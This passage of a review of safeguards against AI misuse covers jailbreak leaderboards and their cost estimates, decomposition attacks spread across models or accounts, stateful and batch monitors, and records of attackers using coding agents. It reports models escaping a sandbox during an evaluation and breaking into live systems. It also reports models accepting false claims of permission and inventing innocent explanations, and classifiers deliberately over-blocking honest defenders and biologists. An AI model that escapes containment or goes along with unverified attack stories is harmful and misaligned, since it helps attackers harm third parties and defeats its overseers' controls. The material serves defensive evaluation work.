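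The check on replies did better. In the static test on Qwen, changing the prompt cut the attacker's success rate from 34% to 18.3%, and checking the reply cut it further to 9.7%. On Llama, the rate fell from 21.7% to 6.0% and then to 4.0%. The check stopped about half of the remaining attacks on Qwen and a third on Llama. These static results don't show how much the check would still help if the attacker had ten tries.

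The layered defence also refused more harmless requests. On 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the changes to the prompt. That is right for Llama, where the check on replies caused only 4 of the 64 refusals. On Qwen, however, the check caused 16 refusals while the total rose by 25, from 24 to 49, so the check probably accounts for most of the increase.

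Because each model checks its own replies, the check is limited by how well the model recognises harm. Both models are also far smaller than those that companies sell access to, and ten tries from a small attacking model are a modest test. But the whole adaptive evaluation took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, so most developers could run something similar.

### FAR.AI's search through known techniques

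FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, tests commercial systems with their safeguards in place. Like Bayoumi and colleagues' test, it is static, but it uses real jailbreaks instead of ready-made requests from a benchmark.

Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half ask for technical information with little legitimate use, and half openly state a harmful aim. The researchers combined their 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

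Running every attack on every request was impractical, so the evaluation had three rounds. Each attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests and counted as universal if they worked on at least 75%.

The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's 500 attacks included 385 and 231, respectively. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but much more efficiently.

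Automated graders decided which attacks had worked. Compared with human judges on 600 replies, the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so there were probably more jailbreaks than the graders found. The miss rate was highest in biology, at 33%. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% and wouldn't count as universal.

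The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The graders may be part of the reason but are unlikely to be all of it, since the red-teamer's attacks produced ten such jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Grading errors don't seem to explain the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI either, because people who checked 100 attempts on an earlier model from each company found no real successes.

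### What the dollar figure means

The headline cost is what FAR.AI spent on a model in the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok in cyberattacks alone.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and has to confirm that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for someone who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first universal one:

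cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s*(*K* − *K*₁)] × *N* × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one try. The attacker tries each attack *K*₁ = 8 times, and a share *s* of the attacks do well enough to get the full test of *K* = 103 tries. *N* is the average number of attacks the attacker must go through. *R* is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and rises if they are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

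Suppose a try costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the first screen, one attack in 50 is universal and *R* is 1. The attacker then averages 17.5 tries per attack (8 + 0.1 × 95) and makes 875 tries in all, which cost about $44. Without the screen, the cost would be about $258.

With this method, the costs in the four domains where universal jailbreaks were found range from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. Cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest domain in the launch announcement but are the most expensive of its four here, so comparisons between domains depend on the method. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

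The figure of about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound. If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random search of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues can therefore be 95% confident that the share is no higher than 0.3%, in which case an attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations on average. They estimate that this would cost at least $14,200.

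The same bound appears for both models in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. The bound reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so it can't show which of the stronger models is safer. It also bounds an average, so a lucky attacker could spend less.

Timm and colleagues name several things that the figures leave out:

- They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they compare difficulty and aren't market prices.
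- They exclude adaptive attacks, which can work especially well against the strongest systems. The $14,200 is therefore no guide to what an adaptive attacker would spend.
- The graders checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would really help someone.

The formula also leaves out bans, which would make an attack on a well-monitored service more expensive. All 360 requests are harmful, so a system that refused everything would have had a perfect result.

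FAR.AI uses the same techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found combination of them reliably produces usable help in these domains. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can pass the standard and still be insecure. Failing is more informative, because other developers already use defences that stop these attacks.

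### Break rates for newer models

OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The security company Gray Swan tests how often single messages and longer conversations get them to help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives these chances of success per attempt for models it reported on in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
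| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, since an attack can succeed once without working on most requests. But if attempts were independent, 50 of them would produce at least one success about half the time at a 1.4% success rate, and 95% of the time at 5.7%. Real attempts are not independent, and repetition helped attackers less than this calculation would predict in Bayoumi and colleagues' study. At the study's static rates, ten independent tries would have beaten the layered defence on 64% of requests for Qwen and 34% for Llama, compared with 45% and 12% in practice.

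Attackers also differ greatly in skill. Gray Swan runs public competitions to collect adaptive attacks, and in one set of figures, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but only 1,179 people had any success, averaging 133 successes each. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November, the success rate per attempt varied across models, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

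In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks for every system they tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

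### Which safeguard stopped the attack

None of these totals shows whether the model's refusal training, a filter on the prompt or a check on the reply stopped a failed attack. FAR.AI's data give some indication, because Timm and colleagues also sent each request without a jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked it before the model wrote anything. These requests contained no jailbreak to detect, so the blocks must mostly come from judging content.

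The table averages the two types of request. The costs are the estimates for an attacker who screens attacks first.

| Domain | Claude Fable 5, blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 |
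| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

The random search found no universal jailbreak wherever a service blocked more than 80% of the plain requests. Gemini and Grok blocked that many only in biology, which was also the only domain where the search found no universal jailbreak for them. This suggests that judging content also helps against disguised requests.

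This is far from proof, because companies that filter biology heavily have probably also put more effort into training their models to refuse such requests. GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted every attack on chemistry and explosives, where its service blocked few plain requests, so something else must have protected it there. That could have been refusal training, a check on the reply or a monitor of the model's reasoning. In an interview introduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was fairly optimistic about defence, partly because developers can now monitor reasoning and internal states. Outsiders can't use the leaderboard to test that explanation, because they can't switch these monitors off.

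An evaluator working with the developer can test a model with some of its safeguards turned off. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release with all safeguards on, with the separate biological classifiers off, and with no biological safeguards at all. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests on one benchmark about evading screening. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused more often. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

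The versions with full safeguards had refused all these requests throughout, so a test of the complete system would not have revealed the fault. This is unusually clear evidence that separate classifiers can protect users when refusal training fails, at least on the requests in that benchmark.

Comparisons between companies can also fail to separate the effects of different safeguard layers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters, and open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, since people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the filters out. But a closed model's higher score could come from its filters, its refusal training or both.

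### What a better test would isolate

Testing only the complete system measures how many attacks succeed, but not how much each safeguard contributes or whether the safeguards miss the same attacks. Suppose 1,000 jailbreak attempts would all succeed against a model with no safeguards. Refusal training alone stops 900, a detector alone stops 950, and 40 attempts get past both. Removing the detector would raise the number of successes from 40 to 100, while removing the refusal training would raise it only to 50, so the detector adds more protection. If the safeguards' misses were independent, only about five attempts would get past both, so the two tend to miss the same attacks.

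The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* allows for testing safeguards together or individually. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, and that outsiders either collect the evidence or assess it. It also recommends repeating the assessment as new jailbreaks appear. The institute distinguishes safeguards within the system from those controlling who can use it, and a dollar figure like FAR.AI's covers only the first kind.

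*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, asks for results on shared benchmarks, including false positive rates on harmless prompts. It also asks for separate results for each major way a company offers a model, since the safeguards can differ. GovAI says current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. Its report *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that methods differ too much between companies for easy comparison.

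A test would need to go further than either proposal to measure the value of attack-agnostic detection. Evaluators could give similar groups of attackers the same requests and the same number of tries against four versions of one system: without safeguards, with refusal training only, with the detector only, and with both. Each group would have to develop its own attacks. Replaying attacks from the complete system would show what each layer had caught, but not what attackers would have tried against another version, because people adapt their attacks to the defence they face.

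The evaluators should also record whether the detector flagged the exchange when the model refuses, or they will miss the cases in which both safeguards worked. A fifth version could replace the attack-agnostic detector with one trained on known attack forms, set to the same false positive rate. The evaluators could then compare how much each detection rate falls on techniques new to both detectors.

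Test reports could also describe jailbreaks in more detail. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Such grades would distinguish an attack that gets one useful answer from one that gets answers across a whole domain.

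The results of even a well-designed test can go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of a 542-prompt biology benchmark on models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November, most scores hardly changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Relaxing a filter could produce such a gain, so evaluators would need to rerun the attacks as well as the harmless prompts.

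## Experiments on harm spread over many requests

In the tests of complete systems, an attack counted as successful if a reply contained something harmful, but some misuse never produces such a reply. For example, a bakery's chatbot might have to keep the recipe for the bakery's best-known cake secret. Over two weeks, a rival asks it which flours the bakery buys, whether the cake contains nuts, how hot the ovens run and how long a cake of that size takes to bake. Home bakers and people with allergies ask the same questions, and each answer is ordinary customer service, but with enough of these answers the rival could work out the recipe.

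Refusing to answer would stop the rival but would also leave people with nut allergies guessing. Strictly speaking, the rival hasn't used a jailbreak, since the chatbot never gave an answer that it should have refused. The rival's prompts are examples of the "mosaic prompts" that Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. A judge that sees only one exchange at a time would find nothing to flag. Later papers call the method a decomposition attack and measure how much attackers gain from it and whether monitors that keep track of earlier exchanges can detect it.

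### Two models that are each safe

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an early experiment in which an attacker combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that often complies but lacks skill. The attacker used the capable model for the difficult, harmless part of each task and the weaker model for the easy, harmful part.

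One test set 300 tasks that each called for working code with a deliberate security flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on 2% of tasks, or 3.3% when it did the harmless and harmful parts separately. When Claude did the harmless part and Llama did the harmful part, they succeeded on 43%. Since splitting the task hardly helped Llama alone, most of the gain must have come from Claude's work.

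The gain varied a lot between weaker models. With help from Claude 3 Opus, Mixtral's success rate rose only from 25% to 31%, and Llama 2 13B reached 4%. All these models are now several generations old, and a security expert might have judged the code differently than GPT-4 did. But detection is still difficult, because a detector on Claude would have found only requests for ordinary code, while the harmful step took place on a model that anyone can run privately.

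### Measuring leaked information

If every reply is harmless, a count of harmful replies is zero however much the attacker learns. In another early study, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measured how much closer the replies brought an attacker to a forbidden answer. Their attacker was a small language model with a multiple-choice question about hazardous biology or chemistry. They recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer before (*p*₀) and after (*p*₁) it questioned a larger model, and defined the leakage as

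leakage = *p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02. Multiplying by *p*₁ keeps the measure low when the attacker still has little confidence in the right answer.

The researchers ran Llama Guard 3 on the larger model's prompts and replies, and used only questions that it flagged. On biology questions, with Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. Decomposition also triggered fewer flags over about six interactions, 0.34 per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. In chemistry, leakage was 0.48 for decomposition and 0.32 for the jailbreak, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

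Researchers can compute the measure only with a known correct answer and an attacker whose probabilities they can read, so a company can't compute it for real users. It is more useful for comparing safeguards before release. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage makes the model less useful to honest users. One such defence withholds replies at random, and does so more often when they could leak more. In the bakery example, the chatbot would sometimes refuse to tell a customer whether the cake contains nuts.

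### Following one account

Small classifiers rarely flag the separate parts of a harmful task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful agent tasks into about six parts each. Three content classifiers, each given one part at a time, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), the revised version of the paper that defined misuse uplift, tests whether an account's history helps to detect misuse. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that guarded models refuse and weak models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1% of them correctly when asked directly, and 19% with the best of four jailbreaks. Decomposition reached 51%, although the weak model that chose the final answers probably guessed some of them correctly. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less often, jailbreaks did slightly better than decomposition.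 Decomposition may therefore become more attractive to attackers as defences against jailbreaks improve.

For single prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on parts of decomposed tasks. Training it on examples of both raised these to 0.89 and 0.76. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each account's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for accounts. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so recognising a pattern across prompts seems to need a more capable model. False positives still increased sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of an account's traffic.

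A monitor can also record what an account has obtained. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) uses expert-written lists of the components each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model marks which components the replies supplied, and the monitor adds them to the account's record. For the cake, the list might be flour, filling, oven temperature and baking time. If one session supplies the flour, another the temperature and a third the flour again, the record is (1, 0, 1, 0), or two components out of four. The monitor flags the account once the record contains a chosen share of the list.

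Isak and Dressman first measured the threat in 1,080 runs on nine models. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions. Some models were no more vulnerable to the last method. The researchers then compared three detectors on a balanced set of 336 scenarios:

| Detector | Detection rate | Precision |
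|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0% | 95% |
| Records components obtained | 75.0% | about 95% |

Memory clearly helped, but the difference between the two detectors with memory is too small to mean much. If half the scenarios were attacks, a precision of 95% would imply a false positive rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, if one account in 10,000 were harmful, only about 0.2% of flags would be correct. The list of components doesn't depend on how an attacker words a request, but the detector can miss any kind of attack the experts left out.

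A model may detect attacks better by reading selected parts of a log than by reading all of it. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared three judges: one that read single sessions, one that read every message in order, and one that read only the 50 highest-ranked fragments. The first two lost about half their detection rate when the attack was visible only across sessions, even though the full log fitted easily into the model's input. Only the third avoided such a large drop. The study is small, with 54 scenarios in each test set, and its judges all came from one family of models.

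### Testing a batch of prompts

Batch-level monitoring checks a collection of requests for misuse instead of judging each request alone. The ICML 2026 paper *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* responds to a finding by Davies and co-authors (2026) that automated, repeatedly refined jailbreaks can evade even the strongest detectors that judge one interaction at a time. The method compares the activations of a batch of incoming prompts with those of an attack-free reference set. It doesn't need examples of jailbreaks or any single prompt unusual enough for an ordinary anomaly detector to flag.

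The null hypothesis of the two-sample test is that the incoming and reference activations come from the same distribution. If they differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, the test rejects this hypothesis and raises an alarm.

Even two sets of normal prompts differ a little, so the alarm needs calibration. One standard method is to pool the two sets, divide the pool at random into new sets of the original sizes and measure the difference between them, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the null hypothesis is true, the real difference is no more likely to be large than any of the random ones. An alarm that sounds only when the real difference exceeds 99% of the random ones will therefore go off for about 1% of normal batches. A service that tests one batch an hour would get a false alarm roughly every four days.

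That rate holds only while normal traffic resembles the reference set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on one set of harmless prompts may give a different false positive rate when harmless traffic changes. The problem is more serious for a two-sample test because it is designed to detect change. Exam season or a new product could trigger a false alarm, and larger batches make the test sensitive to smaller harmless changes.

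Dilution is the other main difficulty. Suppose one feature of the activations averages 0 on normal prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 2 on attacks. If a share *s* of a batch is attacks, the batch average shifts by 2*s*. The average of *n* normal prompts has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, so the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is about 2.33/√*n*.

| Share of attacks | Shift in the average | Chance of an alarm with 1,000 prompts | Batch needed for a 50% chance |
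|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | over 99% | about 135 |
| 1% | 0.02 | about 5% | about 13,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | about 1% | about 1.35 million |

If the share of attacks among the prompts falls tenfold, the batch must be 100 times as large to detect them. When 0.1% of prompts are attacks, a batch of 1,000 is hardly more likely to raise an alarm than a batch with no attacks. A real test would need even more data, because it also has to identify which features differ.

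Grouping prompts by account would help if attacks made up a larger share of one account's traffic than of the whole service's. In this example, 135 prompts from an account where 10% of prompts are attacks are as informative as 1.35 million from a service where 0.1% are. But testing a million accounts separately at a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

The ICML paper reports significantly better detection than standard two-sample tests on a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3. The method also identifies the features that differ, which gives an analyst a starting point. The jailbreaks fell into two nearly unrelated groups, one with elaborate framing and one with direct prompts, which is further evidence that jailbreaks don't all leave the same trace. The result is weak evidence about decomposition, because if each part of a task looks like an ordinary request,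 the batch will stand out only if it contains unusually many such requests.

### Grouping requests across accounts

An attacker with several accounts can keep each account's history looking harmless. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated cyberattacks spread over accounts in this way. An ordinary monitor caught them about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

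Their alternative gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, or a new request is suspicious on its own, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse. Clustering reduces dilution because related parts of an attack tend to be grouped together.

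With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, while the ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate. To catch 85%, the new monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the ordinary one. These are useful gains, but 1.47% is about 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers would have refused. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also found that the new monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

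Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. The researchers used the weaknesses this exposed to improve the monitor. It also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack across sessions and accounts. The researchers accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

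### When the harm is an action

An agent can send an email, delete a file or transfer money before it writes its final reply, so a filter on that reply comes too late to stop those actions. Mia and colleagues found that the reply can look safe even when earlier steps were unsafe.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measure when a monitor raises its first flag. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one example, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a deceptive email, and at message 68 it sends out stolen data. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that is still harmless, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

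The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of decomposed tasks, prompt injections and harmless controls. The table gives results for monitors built on the model Gemma 4, with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | Decomposed tasks flagged | Flagged within the window | Injections flagged | Flagged within the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
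| The intent of the tasks, using the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | above the 10% limit | – |
| The agent's current action, using the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Passages selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The second monitor had an AUROC of only 0.52 on injections, little better than guessing. An injected instruction comes from a web page or an email, so the agent's action can be harmful even when the user's requests are innocent. A monitor that judges the action works for both threats.

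On decomposed tasks, most of the badly timed flags came too early. They often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm and that honest users also take. A company might accept an early flag on a conversation that really is heading for harm, since the flag still prevents it. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, so that no harm happened, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations on most models.

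The timing results slightly overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers chose thresholds using the test data. Setting thresholds in advance lowered the share of decomposed tasks flagged within the window by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and the main tests included no attacker trying to fool the monitor.

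### Stored data, linked accounts and delay

A classifier that judges one exchange can discard the text immediately, but a monitor with memory has to keep some record of past exchanges. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users and treat false positives as an ethical problem. A record of components like Isak and Dressman's could be very small, but an analyst couldn't check a flag without the conversations behind it. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that estimating how common these attacks are would require sensitive logs that its researchers did not have. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how much harm the extra storage would prevent.

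Linking accounts also introduces errors. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses, but a university's shared address could make hundreds of students look like one attacker. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) shows mathematically that if harmless requests also arrive through new identities that the service can't tell apart from an attacker's, stronger protection necessarily blocks more harmless requests. Identity checks could separate the two groups, but would further reduce privacy.

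Delay seems easier to manage. In Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' simulation, about 99% of requests took barely longer than with an ordinary monitor, because only the remaining 1% or so needed the second model. Delay is harder to manage when an agent takes an action, because the system must hold the action until the check is complete or risk being unable to undo it.

None of these monitors covers requests that an attacker sends to another company. If the bakery's rival asks the chatbot half the questions and the flour supplier the other half, neither business has the full set. AI companies could share records of suspicious accounts, though this would expose more user data. They would still have no records of a model running on the attacker's own computer, and in Jones and colleagues' experiment, such a model did the only harmful step.

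## Records from deployed systems

AI companies run several of these monitors on live services, and both the companies and outside investigators publish some of the misuse they find. Unlike experiments, these cases involve real attackers with real aims. But they include only misuse that somebody noticed, so they are better evidence of how attackers behave than of how many attackers a detector catches.

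### Monitors on the newest models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes refusal training backed by classifiers on live traffic. For self-harm and violence, a further safeguard combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests, which could help either an attacker or a defender, when they come from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

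The card's jailbreak tests measure only the model's own refusals, because OpenAI ran them without its production safeguards. Half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, and Astra still refused at a high rate. In a harder test, attackers could adapt over several messages, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt.

OpenAI has also tested its safeguards retrospectively against a real incident. During an evaluation with safeguards deliberately relaxed, its models escaped their sandbox and broke into live systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts open models. Based on the test, OpenAI believes the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the incident. The test was static, since nobody was adapting the attack to those safeguards.

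For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
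| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

Anthropic bases the prohibited category on how much more an activity helps attackers than defenders, so the classifiers don't have to infer why someone is asking. The classifiers will block some honest people by design, because defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, as Anthropic admits.

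Anthropic also sets the threshold so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. This blocks some harmless requests, which Anthropic describes as part of a "safety margin". For the later Fable 5.1, it chose a wide margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that requests are blocked more often than on its model Opus 5.

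### What first exposed each case

Google's threat analysts found a suspected Chinese group using Gemini at several stages of an intrusion campaign, from researching targets to removing stolen data. Google calls its approach to such cases "intelligence-driven"; it draws on what its analysts know about government-backed groups. The approach is attack-agnostic in a way that no content classifier is, because it depends on who is asking, but it is of little use against criminals nobody has studied.

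Anthropic investigators Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) published a wider collection in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which matches a year of misuse investigations to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of the techniques that cyberattackers use. They argue that the results challenge the usual practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or range of techniques. A likely reason is that a model can now supply both the sophistication and the range.

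Other cases came to light without a provider's monitor. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who had installed Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents on a hacked server and used them to attack other systems. The server's owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine. The files included full session logs, with the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning.

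The largest such collection comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, which published its analysis in August 2026. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed the files online. The files came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. No AI company's monitor selected these cases, so they can include attackers the monitors missed.

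### Plain claims of permission

In the logs, Talos found that people usually claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or similar trick. Some people said they owned the equipment, and others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty. Google similarly reports that attackers often pose as security experts when using Gemini.

This is a problem for attack-specific detectors. A sentence claiming permission looks nothing like a jailbreak template, and honest security testers write such sentences every day. A detector trained to recognise them would flag these testers, who most need to use the model.

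Elaborate jailbreaks may still matter. Attackers in these logs had no reason to use them where simply claiming a legitimate purpose was enough, but they might turn to them if models stopped accepting such claims without proof. The logs also concern cybercrime, where much legitimate work looks like an attack, whereas someone seeking help with a nerve agent has fewer believable excuses.

Talos also found attackers splitting tasks, a method previously studied mainly in experiments. One toolkit, Hephaestus, divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents following 15 written procedures, and no agent had the whole objective. Its operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused. A monitor that judged each request alone would probably have missed much of this activity.

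Skill still mattered, as experts built far more capable tools than beginners, who got tools that worked poorly and couldn't repair them. This seems to conflict with Guru and colleagues' doubts about sophistication as a measure of danger, but they can both be right if a model makes a beginner's attack look more advanced without making the beginner much better at completing it.

### When the words are the same

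If an honest tester and an attacker send identical requests, a detector that reads only their text has to give both the same score, so it flags both or neither. Across many such pairs, its detection rate equals its false positive rate at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5. A more capable judge would do no better, because the text doesn't show whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

In several of the Talos cases, however, the rest of the session did contain evidence against the attacker's story.

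- A person with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to stress-test a home network by flooding it with traffic. The model objected repeatedly once the conversation pointed to nearly 2,000 Android televisions under the person's control. By then it had already written the basic tool.
- The operator of a bulk-mail system wanted to send account notices to millions of people. The model first called the plan close to phishing, because the recipients had never signed up. When the operator claimed that they were former users, it reversed its judgement and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.
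- Another person described the work as a hacking competition. The targets were live services, including surveillance cameras, and the model carried out more than 4,200 actions across two sessions.

A content judge that read the whole session and treated each claim as unproven might have caught all three cases. It would need to keep checking throughout the session, because the first request in the television case looked fairly ordinary. These cases are also a reason to use a separate monitor rather than rely on the model itself, which had been working with the user for hours and had accepted the story.

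The models did not refuse consistently. With one Brazilian operator, a model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other sessions, models started password attacks after only a short claim of ownership, and one log recorded about 1.9 million guesses, none successful. Some of the operator's work looked like genuine consulting, but some was aimed at a shared server that the operator had acknowledged the target didn't own.

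In a case that Talos considers legitimate, a researcher gave the model a file listing which systems a bug bounty allowed people to test, which it excluded and how much it paid. Given this context, the model cooperated and helped produce more than 40 organised findings. A detailed file is better evidence of permission than a bare claim, but an attacker could write one too, so checking it against the bounty programme's records would be safer.

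### Wrongful blocks and verified access

Classifiers have also wrongly flagged harmless questions from biologists and their students. When a classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5, the system switches to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut these fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology were among those expected to trigger fewer fallbacks.

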